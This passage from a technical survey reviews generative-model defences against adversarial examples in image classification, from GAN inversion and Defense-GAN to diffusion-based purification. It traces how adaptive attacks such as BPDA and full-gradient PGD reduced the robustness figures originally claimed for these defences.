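*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (Alirezaei and Tasdizen, 2022) replaces the separate generators with a single conditional GAN. Its generator G(z, c) takes a class label c along with the latent code z, so one network can produce trousers or a sandal depending on the label. The method still searches separately for each label, with 10 random restarts of 200 steps each.

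For each class, the search minimises

‖G(z, c) − x‖ − β log P(z),

where log P(z) is the log-probability of the code under the prior, averaged over the numbers in the code, and β = 0.5. The class with the lowest total wins. For a standard normal prior and a code of k numbers, the second term is ‖z‖²/(4k) plus a constant, so this is again a penalty on the squared length of the code.

The triangle-inequality argument still applies because the penalty doesn't depend on x. A perturbation of length ε changes each class's total by at most ε, so the classification stays correct while ε is less than half the gap between the lowest wrong total and the true class's total, again assuming a perfect search.

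Alirezaei and Tasdizen offer a different explanation for why the method should be robust. They suggest that small changes in the input can cause large changes in an ordinary classifier's output because the classifier compresses hundreds of pixels into a few outputs. A generator instead expands a smaller latent vector into an image, and it can produce only a limited set of images. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and the argument from distances doesn't depend on it.

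They also argue that the method doesn't hide its gradients, which was the suspected problem with Defense-GAN. In a projection defence, the input affects the label only through the search. Here it also appears directly in the distance ‖G(z, c) − x‖. At the best code, a small change in z has no first-order effect on the total being minimised, so the attacker can ignore the search and treat the reconstruction as fixed. For the plain squared error, the gradient with respect to the input is simply

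2(x − G(z\*, c)).

The attacker doesn't need to unroll 200 steps, so the method is easier to attack than Defense-GAN appeared to be. This also makes good results under attack more believable.

All the attacks in the next table have ε = 0.3. The two black-box figures in each cell are for different substitute networks. Alirezaei and Tasdizen took the adversarial training results from earlier papers, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

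| Test | Conditional GAN search | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black-box FGSM | 96.09%; 95.63% | 96.54%; 96.68% |
| MNIST, white-box FGSM | 86.38% | 94.90% |
| MNIST, white-box PGD | 85.77% | 92.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, black-box FGSM | 77.56%; 72.13% | 73.93%; 69.45% |
| Fashion-MNIST, white-box FGSM | 41.80% | 73.90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, white-box PGD | 36.92% | 71.70% |

The method held up well against black-box attacks, including on images of clothing, where it did far better than Defense-GAN against attacks made with the same two substitute models. It still classified 94.94 per cent of 1,500 digits correctly under a stronger black-box attack, PGD with ε = 0.4.

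White-box attacks did more damage than attacks made with less knowledge, unlike in the Defense-GAN results. Adversarial training was more accurate in every white-box test, and almost twice as accurate on Fashion-MNIST under PGD.

The 85.77 per cent accuracy on MNIST is also hard to reconcile with the results for ABS. Both methods search each class and penalise unlikely codes, and the attacks had the same limit of 0.3, but a similar multi-step attack using estimated gradients left ABS with 13 per cent accuracy. The conditional GAN may be a much better generator for this purpose, or the 2022 attack may have been weaker than it could have been.

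### Why the code penalty matters

Alirezaei and Tasdizen also ran their method without the penalty. Accuracy fell from 97.50 to 86.71 per cent on unaltered MNIST digits and from 84.48 to 82.08 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. They attribute the difference to regularisation, meaning that the penalty discourages extreme codes, but they don't explain how such codes lead to wrong labels.

Searching without a penalty probably makes the wrong classes match the input better. A search under the label 8 can then reach codes far outside the prior, where the generator was never trained to draw a proper 8, and find an odd image that happens to resemble the input. The true class usually has a good match among ordinary codes already, so it gains less from the wider search. In terms of the guarantee, d shrinks while r stays about the same.

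Suppose the input is a 5. Under the label 5, the search finds a match at distance 2, using a code whose entries are all 1 or −1. Under the label 8, it finds a closer match, at distance 1.9, but the code's entries are all 4 or −4. Distance alone would make the answer 8. The penalty adds 0.25 to the first distance and 4 to the second, for totals of 2.25 and 5.9, so the answer becomes 5.

Creswell and Bharath got closer reconstructions without clipping, which helps when the aim is to copy a single image, but a classifier needs reconstructions from the wrong classes to be poor.

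The penalty here both guides the search and counts towards the final choice of class. The experiment removed both uses at once, so it doesn't show which matters more. It is also unclear why Fashion-MNIST lost so little. Perhaps more of its errors come from garments that look alike, such as shirts and pullovers, which can be confused even with ordinary codes.

### When one class can imitate another

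A penalty on unlikely codes can't help when an ordinary code for the wrong class already produces a good match. Wang and colleagues show a handwritten 5 that both their GAN and VAE systems mislabelled, because the GAN trained only on 8s and the VAE trained on 6s could each produce a similar image. They saw similar problems with newer types of GAN known for high-quality images, including the Wasserstein GAN.

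In such cases, the ranges of the classes overlap or nearly do. If an input lies in both ranges, r and d are both zero, and so is the guarantee. If it lies only in the wrong class's range, the rule will give the wrong answer even without an attacker. A better search makes this worse because it is more likely to find the imitation.

A more flexible generator can match more of the unusual images in its own class, which reduces r, but it can also match more images from other classes, which reduces d. A generator that could produce every possible image would reconstruct every input perfectly, so it would be useless as a classifier. Wang and colleagues and Schott and colleagues both tuned the length of their codes for accuracy, which balances the two effects on ordinary digits but not necessarily on attacked ones.

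Wang and colleagues suggest two remedies but test neither. One is to replace pixel distance with a measure that better distinguishes a real 5 from an 8 distorted to look like one. A neural network could learn such a measure, but they warn that the search could then exploit the network by finding images that score well but don't resemble the input. This would reintroduce the kind of vulnerable network the method was supposed to remove. The other remedy is to train each generator so that it can't produce images of other classes. Some GANs have a setting that reduces variety to improve image quality, and less variety might stop the generator of 8s from producing stray 5s, though it would presumably also exclude some unusual but genuine 8s.

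A single search can also optimise the code and the class label together, instead of a separate search for each class. *Image Decomposition and Classification through a Generative Model* (2019) does this with a conditional VAE. The model could recognise overlapping objects, and combinations of parts that were absent from its training. It also resisted several attacks well, especially large ones, but the paper leaves PGD attacks and CIFAR-10 for later work.

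More recent work builds generative classifiers from newer kinds of generator. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) uses a visual autoregressive model, which generates an image in successive stages. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) finds that generative classifiers have significant advantages on realistic tests where the data differ from the training set. It also describes the amount of computation they currently need to run as "impractically high", especially for those based on diffusion models.

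## The case against: attackers who know the defence

The search was supposed to both clean images and stop attackers. Sceptics reply that it only hides the gradient that standard attacks follow. The images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who finds them some other way will succeed. Projection also leaves the classifier unchanged, so the classifier will still mislabel any image from the generator that it mislabelled before.

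Schott and colleagues expect such images because many adversarial examples look normal to people, so a generator that covers normal pictures well may cover some of these too. They think almost any dataset with a natural amount of variation allows a change that fools the classifier, and that the right input can make the projection produce that change.

### How a defence hides its gradient

A gradient-based attack raises the classifier's loss by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that increases the loss fastest. If the computed gradient is zero, random or wrong, the attack stalls, even when an adversarial example is close by. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. The cause may be an operation without a useful derivative,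 randomness at test time, or a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They put Defense-GAN in the last group because an attacker who unrolls its search has to differentiate through hundreds of steps.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found obfuscated gradients in seven. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. One of these, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, about as much as originally claimed.

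Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of a hidden gradient, two of which appeared in Defense-GAN's original tests. Black-box attacks on clothing images did more damage than white-box ones, and the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the most vulnerable model on only 30 per cent of images, even with no limit on the L2 length of its perturbations. A third symptom is a multi-step attack that does less damage than a single-step one. Alirezaei and Tasdizen quote white-box accuracies for Defense-GAN of 98.1 per cent under single-step FGSM and 98.9 per cent under multi-step PGD on MNIST, and 81.4 and 85.2 per cent on Fashion-MNIST.

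Alirezaei and Tasdizen attribute the hidden gradient to the fact that many inputs share the same closest point on the range, so they expect the projected image to change very little when the input changes. But this applies only to changes perpendicular to the range. In the linear case, the projection AAᵀx has the derivative AAᵀ, which fully preserves changes along the range. A useful gradient therefore exists, but it is difficult to compute through the search.

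At an exact minimum, the attacker can even ignore the search's history. The derivative of the error with respect to the code is zero there, and it has to stay zero when the input changes slightly. If H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the code, and M the matrix of mixed derivatives with respect to the code and the input, this means

H (dz\*/dx) + M = 0, or dz\*/dx = −H⁻¹M.

In the toy generator (z, z²) with input (1, 0.5), H is 7.56 and the entry of M for the first pixel is −2. This makes −M/H 0.26, the same ratio that unrolling the search eventually reached. This method needs a search that converges and an invertible H, but it doesn't get harder as the number of steps grows.

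Athalye and colleagues also argue that a slow attack is not a sign of a good defence. If an adversarial example takes one second to make against one defence and ten against another that is otherwise equal, they count the two as equally robust. A real attacker might care about the difference, but probably not if it is only seconds or minutes per image.

They also describe a cruder way round the search, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A projection normally returns something close to its input, so the attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if the defence had returned its input unchanged. Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many steps.

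PixelDefend, which cleans an image pixel by pixel, had a claimed accuracy of 46 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The BPDA attack reduced its accuracy to 9 per cent. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier gave no more protection than the classifier alone.

### Misclassified images on the generator's own range

To find out whether projection removes errors, Athalye and colleagues first assumed that Defense-GAN's search was perfect. A perfect search returns any image in the generator's range unchanged, so a misclassified image inside the range would pass straight through. They looked for one near each original digit x by minimising

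‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)) over z.

The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second, ℓ, is low when the classifier misclassifies the new image, and c sets the balance between the two terms. This objective avoids the defender's search, so the gradient only has to pass through the generator once.

The attack succeeded every time and took less than a minute per image. The average change had an L2 length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Even a perfect projection would therefore have forced the attacker to make changes only 1.46 times as large on average.

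The linear model predicts a factor of about 2.8 for a 100-number code if the classifier's gradient points in a random direction. The measured factor is only 2.1, though the comparison is rough because real generators are curved. Even 2.1 overstates the protection that comes from restricting the attacker's directions, because part of it comes from the gap between the original digit and the generator's best copy of it. The directions that matter to the classifier seem to overlap heavily with the ones the generator can draw, which isn't surprising, since both networks were trained on the same digits.

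### Why the imperfect search helped

These images didn't fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search stops after a fixed number of steps and often returns a slightly different image, even when the input was already in the generator's range.

The toy generator shows how this happens. Suppose an attacker knows that the classifier mislabels (0.9, 0.81), which lies on the parabola at z = 0.9. A perfect projection would return it unchanged. A search that starts at z = 0 and takes two steps of the usual size reaches only z = 0.772 and returns (0.772, 0.596), which the classifier may label correctly. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change tends to stop just beyond the classifier's boundary, so a small shift can undo the attack.

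Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the search as it actually ran. This reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55 per cent, with successful perturbations up to an L2 length of about 4.0. Their attacker, unlike the one in the original Defense-GAN tests, didn't know the random starting codes. Alirezaei and Tasdizen report an accuracy of 26.61 per cent under BPDA on Fashion-MNIST.

According to Athalye and colleagues, the principle behind Defense-GAN gives 0 per cent accuracy in theory, and only flaws in the search prevented their best attack from working. The remaining 55 per cent is therefore not due to the idea of projection. A more thorough search copies clean images better, but it also comes closer to a perfect projection, which attack images within the generator's range always defeat.

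### The defenders who changed their minds

Jalal and colleagues had noticed the same problem in 2017, while they were still defending Invert-and-Classify. They searched for pairs of codes, z and z′, that give similar images but very different classifier outputs:

maximise ‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖², subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖² ≤ s².

Here C gives the classifier's probabilities, and s is the greatest distance allowed between the two images. They call this attack "overpowered" because neither image has to be close to a real photograph. The maximum also limits the effect of a search mistake. If the search wrongly returns G(z′) for the input G(z), the classifier's output can't change by more than the maximum, provided the two images are within s of each other.

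They tried this on a classifier that labels faces by gender. The limit s² was 2.46, which is an average squared difference of 0.0002 per colour value on a scale from −1 to 1. After 10,000 steps, 93 per cent of the pairs were acceptably close, and in 57 per cent of those the classifier labelled the two images differently. The differences were small but often relevant, such as a trace of facial hair or slightly wider eyes. Some faces were ambiguous even to people, but the classifier was almost certain about them.

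None of the pairs fooled the complete system, again because the search didn't recover the exact codes. Jalal and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they would not hope to rely on this noise for security, but they kept the projection and proposed retraining the classifier that receives its output.

A later attack, which had changed the researchers' minds by 2019, reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3 per cent. The earlier test, with the same perturbation limit, had left it at 55 per cent. With the defence's original settings, accuracy under the new attack was 5 per cent. The accuracy of Invert-and-Classify, the researchers' own method, fell to 0 per cent. The imperfect search gave protection only until someone built an attack that could cope with it.

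An L2 limit of 4.0 is large for MNIST. The median change needed to fool Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), the classifier with one VAE per digit, was 2.3, so ABS would presumably also do badly at 4.0. The 3 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how well Defense-GAN would resist much smaller changes. The on-range test suggests it would help somewhat, since a perfect projection raised the average length of the change needed from 1.45 to 2.1, but this is a far smaller gain than the original results implied.

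Small changes within the generator's range can also fool classifiers that don't project their inputs first. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) tested five classifiers on each of three image tasks by changing latent codes instead of pixels. The changes that altered the predicted label were often hard to see.

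Resistance to these changes correlated with accuracy on ordinary images but not with resistance to ordinary adversarial examples. Classifiers that better resisted ordinary adversarial examples did, however, force the attacker to make larger changes in pixel space. Conventional adversarial training may therefore only partly protect a classifier behind a projection.

### Training the classifier on pairs of nearby images

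If the classifier gives very different answers to neighbouring generated images, the defender can train it not to. Jalal and colleagues call this the Robust Manifold Defense. It chooses the classifier's weights to minimise

(1 − μ) · (ordinary training loss) + μ · (largest output difference between nearby generated images),

where μ is between 0 and 1. During training, the attack repeatedly finds new pairs that the current classifier treats too differently, and the weights then change to reduce the difference.

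On faces, the retrained classifier kept its 97 per cent accuracy on clean images when used without projection. The same 10,000-step attack now produced different labels in 22 per cent of pairs, down from 57 per cent. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two outputs fell from 2.47 to 0.08, so the remaining disagreements were mostly near the decision boundary. The retrained classifier still gave different labels to 18 per cent of the pairs found against the old one.

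In the better-known 2019 results on MNIST, training on pairs raised accuracy from 91.88 to 96.26 per cent against perturbations of L2 length 1.5. ABS scored 80 per cent at the same limit, but under different attacks. The limit is also well below the 4.0 used to break Defense-GAN, so the 96.26 and 3 per cent figures come from different tests.

This works against the attack, but the sceptics' main point still holds. The generator helps by supplying difficult training examples, and the improvement is in the classifier. The training attack explores only images the generator can produce, so its value also depends on how well the generator covers the real data.

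### Why classification by reconstruction leaves the gradient visible

The other reply is to drop the separate classifier and use the reconstruction error to choose the class. A short derivation shows why the attacker can then ignore the search.

Let e(x, z) = ‖G(z) − x‖² be the squared error for one class, and let E(x) = e(x, z\*) be its value at the best code. If x changes, E changes directly, and it also changes because z\* moves. The chain rule gives

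dE/dx = ∂e/∂x + (dz\*/dx)ᵀ ∂e/∂z.

The second term contains the entire difficulty of the search. But at an exact minimum ∂e/∂z is zero, so the term disappears, leaving

dE/dx = 2(x − G(z\*)).

This simplification doesn't apply to a projection defence, because its final output is a classifier's loss, while z\* minimises the reconstruction error. The derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to z is generally not zero at z\*, so dz\*/dx still matters.

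In the toy example, x is (1, 0.5) and its reconstruction is (0.794, 0.630), so the formula gives a gradient of about (0.413, −0.260). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 and repeating the search increases the squared error by 0.0042, from 0.0594 to 0.0636, close to the 0.0041 predicted from the gradient.

The cancellation is only approximate if the search stops early. After two steps, the formula gives (0.502, −0.121), whereas the true gradient of the two-step search is (0.295, −0.224). The sizes are quite wrong, but both signs are right, and FGSM uses only the signs, so an attacker could still use the formula.

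Alirezaei and Tasdizen make a weaker version of the argument. They keep the derivative of G(z, c) with respect to x in their formula, and say only that the gradient remains usable even if that derivative is broken. They are right that the score doesn't inherently hide its gradient, but this doesn't establish that their classifier is robust, which depends on how well the attacks used that gradient.

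### Was the 2022 evaluation strong enough?

In Alirezaei and Tasdizen's MNIST tests, white-box PGD lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points more than FGSM, which suggests that the multi-step attack may have made little progress.

Their choice of attack loss could explain this. It is a hinge loss, averaged over the C classes:

(1/C) · Σ max(0, 1 − S(y) + S(i)), with the sum over every wrong class i.

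The score S of a class is the negative of the sum of its distance and code penalty, and S(y) is the score of the true class. The attacker tries to increase this loss. However, if the true class's score is more than 1 above every other class's, every term in the loss is zero and stays zero when the image changes slightly, so the attack has no gradient to follow.

If a digit is at distance 2 from its true class and 6 from the nearest wrong class, with equal code penalties, its lead is 4, so the loss is flat and FGSM would leave the digit unchanged. PGD would be stuck too, unless it began from a random point that narrowed the lead enough. The failure would come from the attack's loss, since the model's own gradient was usable. How much this inflated the published accuracy depends on how many digits had leads that wide, but those digits also seem the safest, and a fair test would have to attack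 them properly.

The 2022 paper also used a narrow range of attacks. Its white-box attacks were FGSM and PGD. Schott and colleagues had attacked ABS with exact gradients where available, numerically estimated gradients, and adversarial examples made for other networks. They also used their own Latent Descent attack and attacks that use only the final label, so hidden gradients don't affect them.

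Alirezaei and Tasdizen say that BPDA doesn't apply to their method because there is no hidden gradient to replace. That seems right, but an adaptive attack doesn't have to use BPDA. Latent Descent already existed for this kind of classifier and would have been a natural test.

They also compare their results with Defense-GAN's 55 per cent under BPDA and conclude that their method does much better. But that figure came from a test with an L2 limit, while theirs come from tests with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, so the comparison doesn't show how large the advantage is.

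### What white-box attacks do to other generative classifiers

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) gives a better idea of what an attacker can do when the gradient isn't hidden. Its "deep Bayes" classifiers use VAEs to estimate the joint probability of the image and each label, then choose the label with the highest probability. At test time they draw 10 samples from an encoder for each class instead of searching for a latent code.

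They built four versions that connect the image, its label and its code in different ways. They attacked each one with white-box PGD and with SPSA, a black-box method that estimates gradients by making small changes to the input and watching the classifier's scores. The tests used 1,000 MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, and aeroplane and frog images from CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.05. For CIFAR-10, they attacked only images that all their models had originally classified correctly.

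| Version | Image depends on | Digits, PGD | Digits, SPSA | Aeroplanes and frogs, PGD | Aeroplanes and frogs, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | code and label | 4.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 96.4% |
| GFY | code and label | 2.3% | 55.9% | 67.3% | 96.3% |
| GBZ | code only | 29.7% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| GBY | code only | 7.4% | 71.0% | 67.9% | 96.4% |

The attack with exact gradients was far more effective than the one with estimated gradients, as expected when a defence doesn't hide its gradients. Attacks through substitute networks were also weaker than white-box PGD. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness they found.

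But three of the four versions classified fewer than 8 per cent of digits correctly under PGD, although all four had scored above 98 per cent on clean digits.

The 2022 paper's 85.77 per cent under PGD was already hard to reconcile with the results for ABS, and now looks even more unusual. Li and colleagues' models are an imperfect comparison because they use an encoder at test time, which gives the attacker an extra network to exploit. Still, the simplest explanation is that the 2022 paper used a weak attack.

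Their strong black-box results also warrant some caution. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer fairly well from one generative classifier to another, but poorly between generative and ordinary classifiers. The black-box attacks on the conditional GAN used ordinary networks as substitutes. An attacker who guessed the type of defence and trained a generative substitute might do considerably better, even without knowing anything else about the target.

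The results under L2 are more favourable to generative classifiers. When Li and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack on digits, many of the successful examples were ambiguous to people and seemed to lie between the original digit and the wrong answer. Schott and colleagues had already seen the same thing with a different model, ABS. An attacker who has to make a 4 look partly like a 9 is changing the digit itself more than exploiting a quirk of the classifier.

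Model structure also affects robustness. GBZ was by far the most robust version in the PGD tests. The image it generates depends on the label only through the code, so the decoder cannot ignore the code and rely on the label. In further tests, a shorter code improved resistance to L-infinity attacks in models of this kind.

Fully generative models performed poorly on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, so Li and colleagues trained generative classifiers on features from VGG16, an ordinary image network. The classifiers were about 90 per cent accurate on clean images and resisted L-infinity attacks better than VGG16 alone. Features from a middle layer worked better than those from a later one. However, an attacker can still target the feature network, which is the sort of component ABS was designed to avoid.

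## The case for diffusion models in place of a latent-code search

One reply to these attacks is that projection was a good idea but the generators were too weak for it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) note in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that these defences usually did worse than adversarial training, and that people usually blame the generator. GANs, for example, tend to leave out some of the variety in their training images. Diffusion models produce better images and cover more of that variety, so they might make projection work for photographs, whereas GANs made it work only for digits.

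Diffusion models extended the idea to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, most of the new defences no longer search for a latent code, and much of their apparent robustness disappeared when the attacks improved.

### How a diffusion model works

Training begins by adding random noise to real images. At noise level t, a clean image x becomes

xₜ = √αₜ · x + σₜ · ε,

where ε is a fresh draw of standard normal noise, with one number for each pixel value. In the usual version, σₜ² = 1 − αₜ. As t rises, αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so noise gradually replaces the image. A neural network receives xₜ and t and produces a guess, ε̂, at the noise. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε̂ − ε‖² over many images, noise draws and noise levels.

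For example, if a pixel has the value 0.8, and α = 0.64, σ = 0.6 and ε = −0.5, the noisy pixel is √0.64 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. If the network predicts −0.4 for the noise, the implied clean pixel is (0.34 + 0.6 × 0.4)/√0.64 = 0.725, which is close to the original.

The model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the estimated noise at each step. The standard procedure also adds some new noise each time. A deterministic version adds none, so the starting noise alone determines the final image and serves as its latent code.

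This code is much larger than a GAN's, with as many numbers as the image has (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours). In the linear model of projection, a code that long would remove none of the perturbation. A thorough search over the starting noise could probably reproduce almost any input, perturbation included, so a diffusion defence needs another way to remove the perturbation.

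### Searching for the starting noise

Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo (2023) stay closest to Defense-GAN in *DiffDefense*, which performs latent-space inversion with a diffusion model as the generator. They draw the starting noise at random, generate an image from it, and measure the squared pixel distance between that image and the input. They then adjust the noise by gradient descent and repeat the generation and measurement.

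The search takes five gradient steps, whereas Defense-GAN usually took 200. Stopping early may keep the perturbation out of the output, as a GAN's narrow range did, because the perturbation is fainter than the digit and the output would match it later.

On MNIST, PGD with ε = 0.3 reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.81 per cent, and the defence raised it to 95.94 per cent. Under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, the defence raised accuracy from 1.26 to 88.09 per cent. It lowered accuracy on clean digits only slightly, from 99.14 to 99.06 per cent. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, it raised accuracy under PGD from 26.83 to 84.85 per cent.

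But Silva and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the classifier, and they report no attack that takes gradients through the reconstruction. Defense-GAN also did well before attackers adapted to its search. When Silva and colleagues compared the two methods under FGSM, Defense-GAN with its usual 200 steps and 10 restarts scored 91.55 per cent, slightly above DiffDefense's best result of 89.95. These tests cover only small greyscale images and offer little evidence that a better generator makes the search robust to attack.

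### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure, Nie and colleagues' method, replaces the search with a diffusion model. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the input using the formula for xₜ, then runs the denoising process from that noise level back to a clean image. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

*Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (2022) describes a similar procedure as effectively projecting the input onto the learned set of images. It has the same purpose as Defense-GAN but is only loosely related to inversion. The noisy image acts as a kind of code, but the defence draws it at random and never measures how well the output matches the input.

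Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but too much noise erases the object. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) varied the number of noising steps from 30 to 300, out of 1,000. As the number of steps increased, accuracy on clean images fell, while accuracy under attack rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

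The proof doesn't establish how much noise is enough. With the 100 steps typical for CIFAR-10, the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about five times the largest change the attacker can make to one pixel under the usual limit of 8/255, so the noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel. However, the attacker can coordinate changes to all 3,072 values, giving a perturbation with a total length of about 3.3 in the noisy image. The noise along the perturbation's direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.32, about a tenth of that length, so a network that responds to the whole pattern could still detect it.

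DiffPure nevertheless did far better than GAN inversion in a direct comparison. Nie and colleagues used BPDA at ε = 16/255 to attack a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph wears glasses.

| Purifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.43% | 0.00% |
| GAN, search only | 97.76% | 10.80% |
| GAN, encoder and search | 99.37% | 26.37% |
| GAN, encoder only | 93.95% | 75.00% |
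| DiffPure | 93.77% | 90.63% |

The purifiers that kept clean accuracy highest did worst under attack. One explanation is that a purifier that reproduces the input faithfully also reproduces the perturbation. Another is that BPDA works best on faithful purifiers, because it computes gradients as if the defence returned the input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, which makes BPDA a poor approximation of their gradients. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates DiffPure's lead.

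### What better attacks did to the results

Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, which needs the gradient of the whole defence. Storing the result of every denoising operation to compute this gradient takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

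Lee and Kim replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same total amount of noise, and calculated the shorter process's gradient directly. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD attack was 74.38 per cent with adjoint gradients and 46.84 per cent with Lee and Kim's gradients.

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) computed the gradient through the full process. They stored only some intermediate results and recalculated the rest, a technique called checkpointing. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. In some of that code, for example, rounding gave the recalculated steps slightly different noise levels from the original ones.

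Randomness is a separate problem for the attacker, because DiffPure draws new noise each time and the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over several runs, a method called expectation over transformation. The random error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, to about 22 per cent of its single-run size with 20 runs and 9 per cent with 128. *ADBM* (2024) also combines full gradients with many runs and many attack steps, and describes the computation as worthwhile to avoid a false sense of security.

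Removing the randomness from DiffPure's denoising shows how much that randomness contributed. In the original tests, DiffPure scored 70.64 per cent with random denoising and 39.86 without it, a gap of 31 points. In Lee and Kim's tests with a similar amount of noise, the scores were 44.77 and 37.15 per cent, a gap of only 8. The settings differ in other ways, but much of the original advantage seems to have come from disrupting the attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) similarly argues that these defences mainly evade effective attack directions and cannot purify the perturbation.

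The final change is in what counts as a success for the attacker. Suppose each run of the defence has a 10 per cent chance of mislabelling a certain image. A single test will usually find the correct label, but if the attacker can submit the image 10 times, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) warns that testing only one run underestimates this risk. The defender can reduce it by purifying the image several times and taking a majority vote, which would almost never be wrong in this example.

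The table compares the original claims with later results at the same perturbation limits, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. MimicDiffusion is a newer purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The numbers in brackets are how many purified copies the evaluators checked for an error. All "any error" and majority-vote figures come from Kassis and colleagues.

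| Defence, dataset and classifier | Claimed | Later, one purification | Later, any error counts | Later, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% | 46.84% (Lee and Kim) | 30.86% (20) | not given |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29% | 51.13% (Lee and Kim); 44.53% (Chen and colleagues) | 17.19% (10) | 39.45% |
| MimicDiffusion, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.67% | not given | 2.73% (128) | 25.78% |
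| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 38.71% (Lee and Kim) | not given | not given |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | not given | 12.11% (8) | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 43.18% | not given | 21.09% (8) | 32.81% |

The small drop for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is not very reassuring, because Lee and Kim used only 20 attack steps there, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. The "any error" figures apply to a service that lets people resubmit an image freely. The majority-vote figures are fairer to a defender who can run several purifications, but they are still well below the original claims.

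Lee and Kim also tried to improve the defence by purifying each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later. This version scored 55.82 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier, compared with 66.01 for the best adversarially trained network of the same size. On ImageNet, their method did better than adversarial training, scoring 42.15 per cent to its 39.11.

Nie and colleagues reported that purification and adversarial training worked even better together. In Lee and Kim's tests, however, purification weakened adversarially trained classifiers. One classifier's accuracy fell from 69.03 to 58.24 per cent with 100 noising steps, and to 52.97 per cent with 200.

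### Staying close to the input

Some purifiers steer denoising to keep the output similar to the input. This makes them more like latent-space inversion, which also optimizes for a match to the input. Lee and Kim tested one such purifier, GDMP, without steering and with steering based on either squared pixel distance or SSIM, which compares image structure.

| GDMP on CIFAR-10 | No attack | BPDA | Gradients through the defence |
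|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel distance | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Steering improved the copies of clean images, but it also gave the attacker more influence over the output. Testing with BPDA showed almost none of this added influence. MimicDiffusion depends on steering even more, because the input affects its output only through steering. Its claimed 92.67 per cent was measured with an attack that didn't compute the gradient through the steering correctly.

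These results suggest that projection needed more than a better generator. A diffusion model can copy clean images very well, but requiring a close copy makes it easier for the perturbation to survive.

### Is the denoiser or the classifier to blame?

Chen and colleagues observed that adversarial examples couldn't make the diffusion model produce an image of a different class, although some of the perturbation survived. They blame the classifier that receives the purified image, much as Schott and colleagues did with Defense-GAN.

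Kassis and colleagues argue that the attack mainly targets the diffusion model. They prove that following the classifier's gradient through the defence also steers the denoising process towards outputs that the classifier mislabels. However, the proof treats the attacker's changes to the input as if they changed the network's weights, which stay fixed. It shows that the attack can work through the denoiser, but not that the denoiser is a greater weakness than the classifier.

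The two accounts are compatible, since the attacker may need to change the denoiser's output only slightly if the classifier is sensitive to that change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* offers some support for this, finding that purification usually weakens or redirects perturbations and rarely restores the original image.

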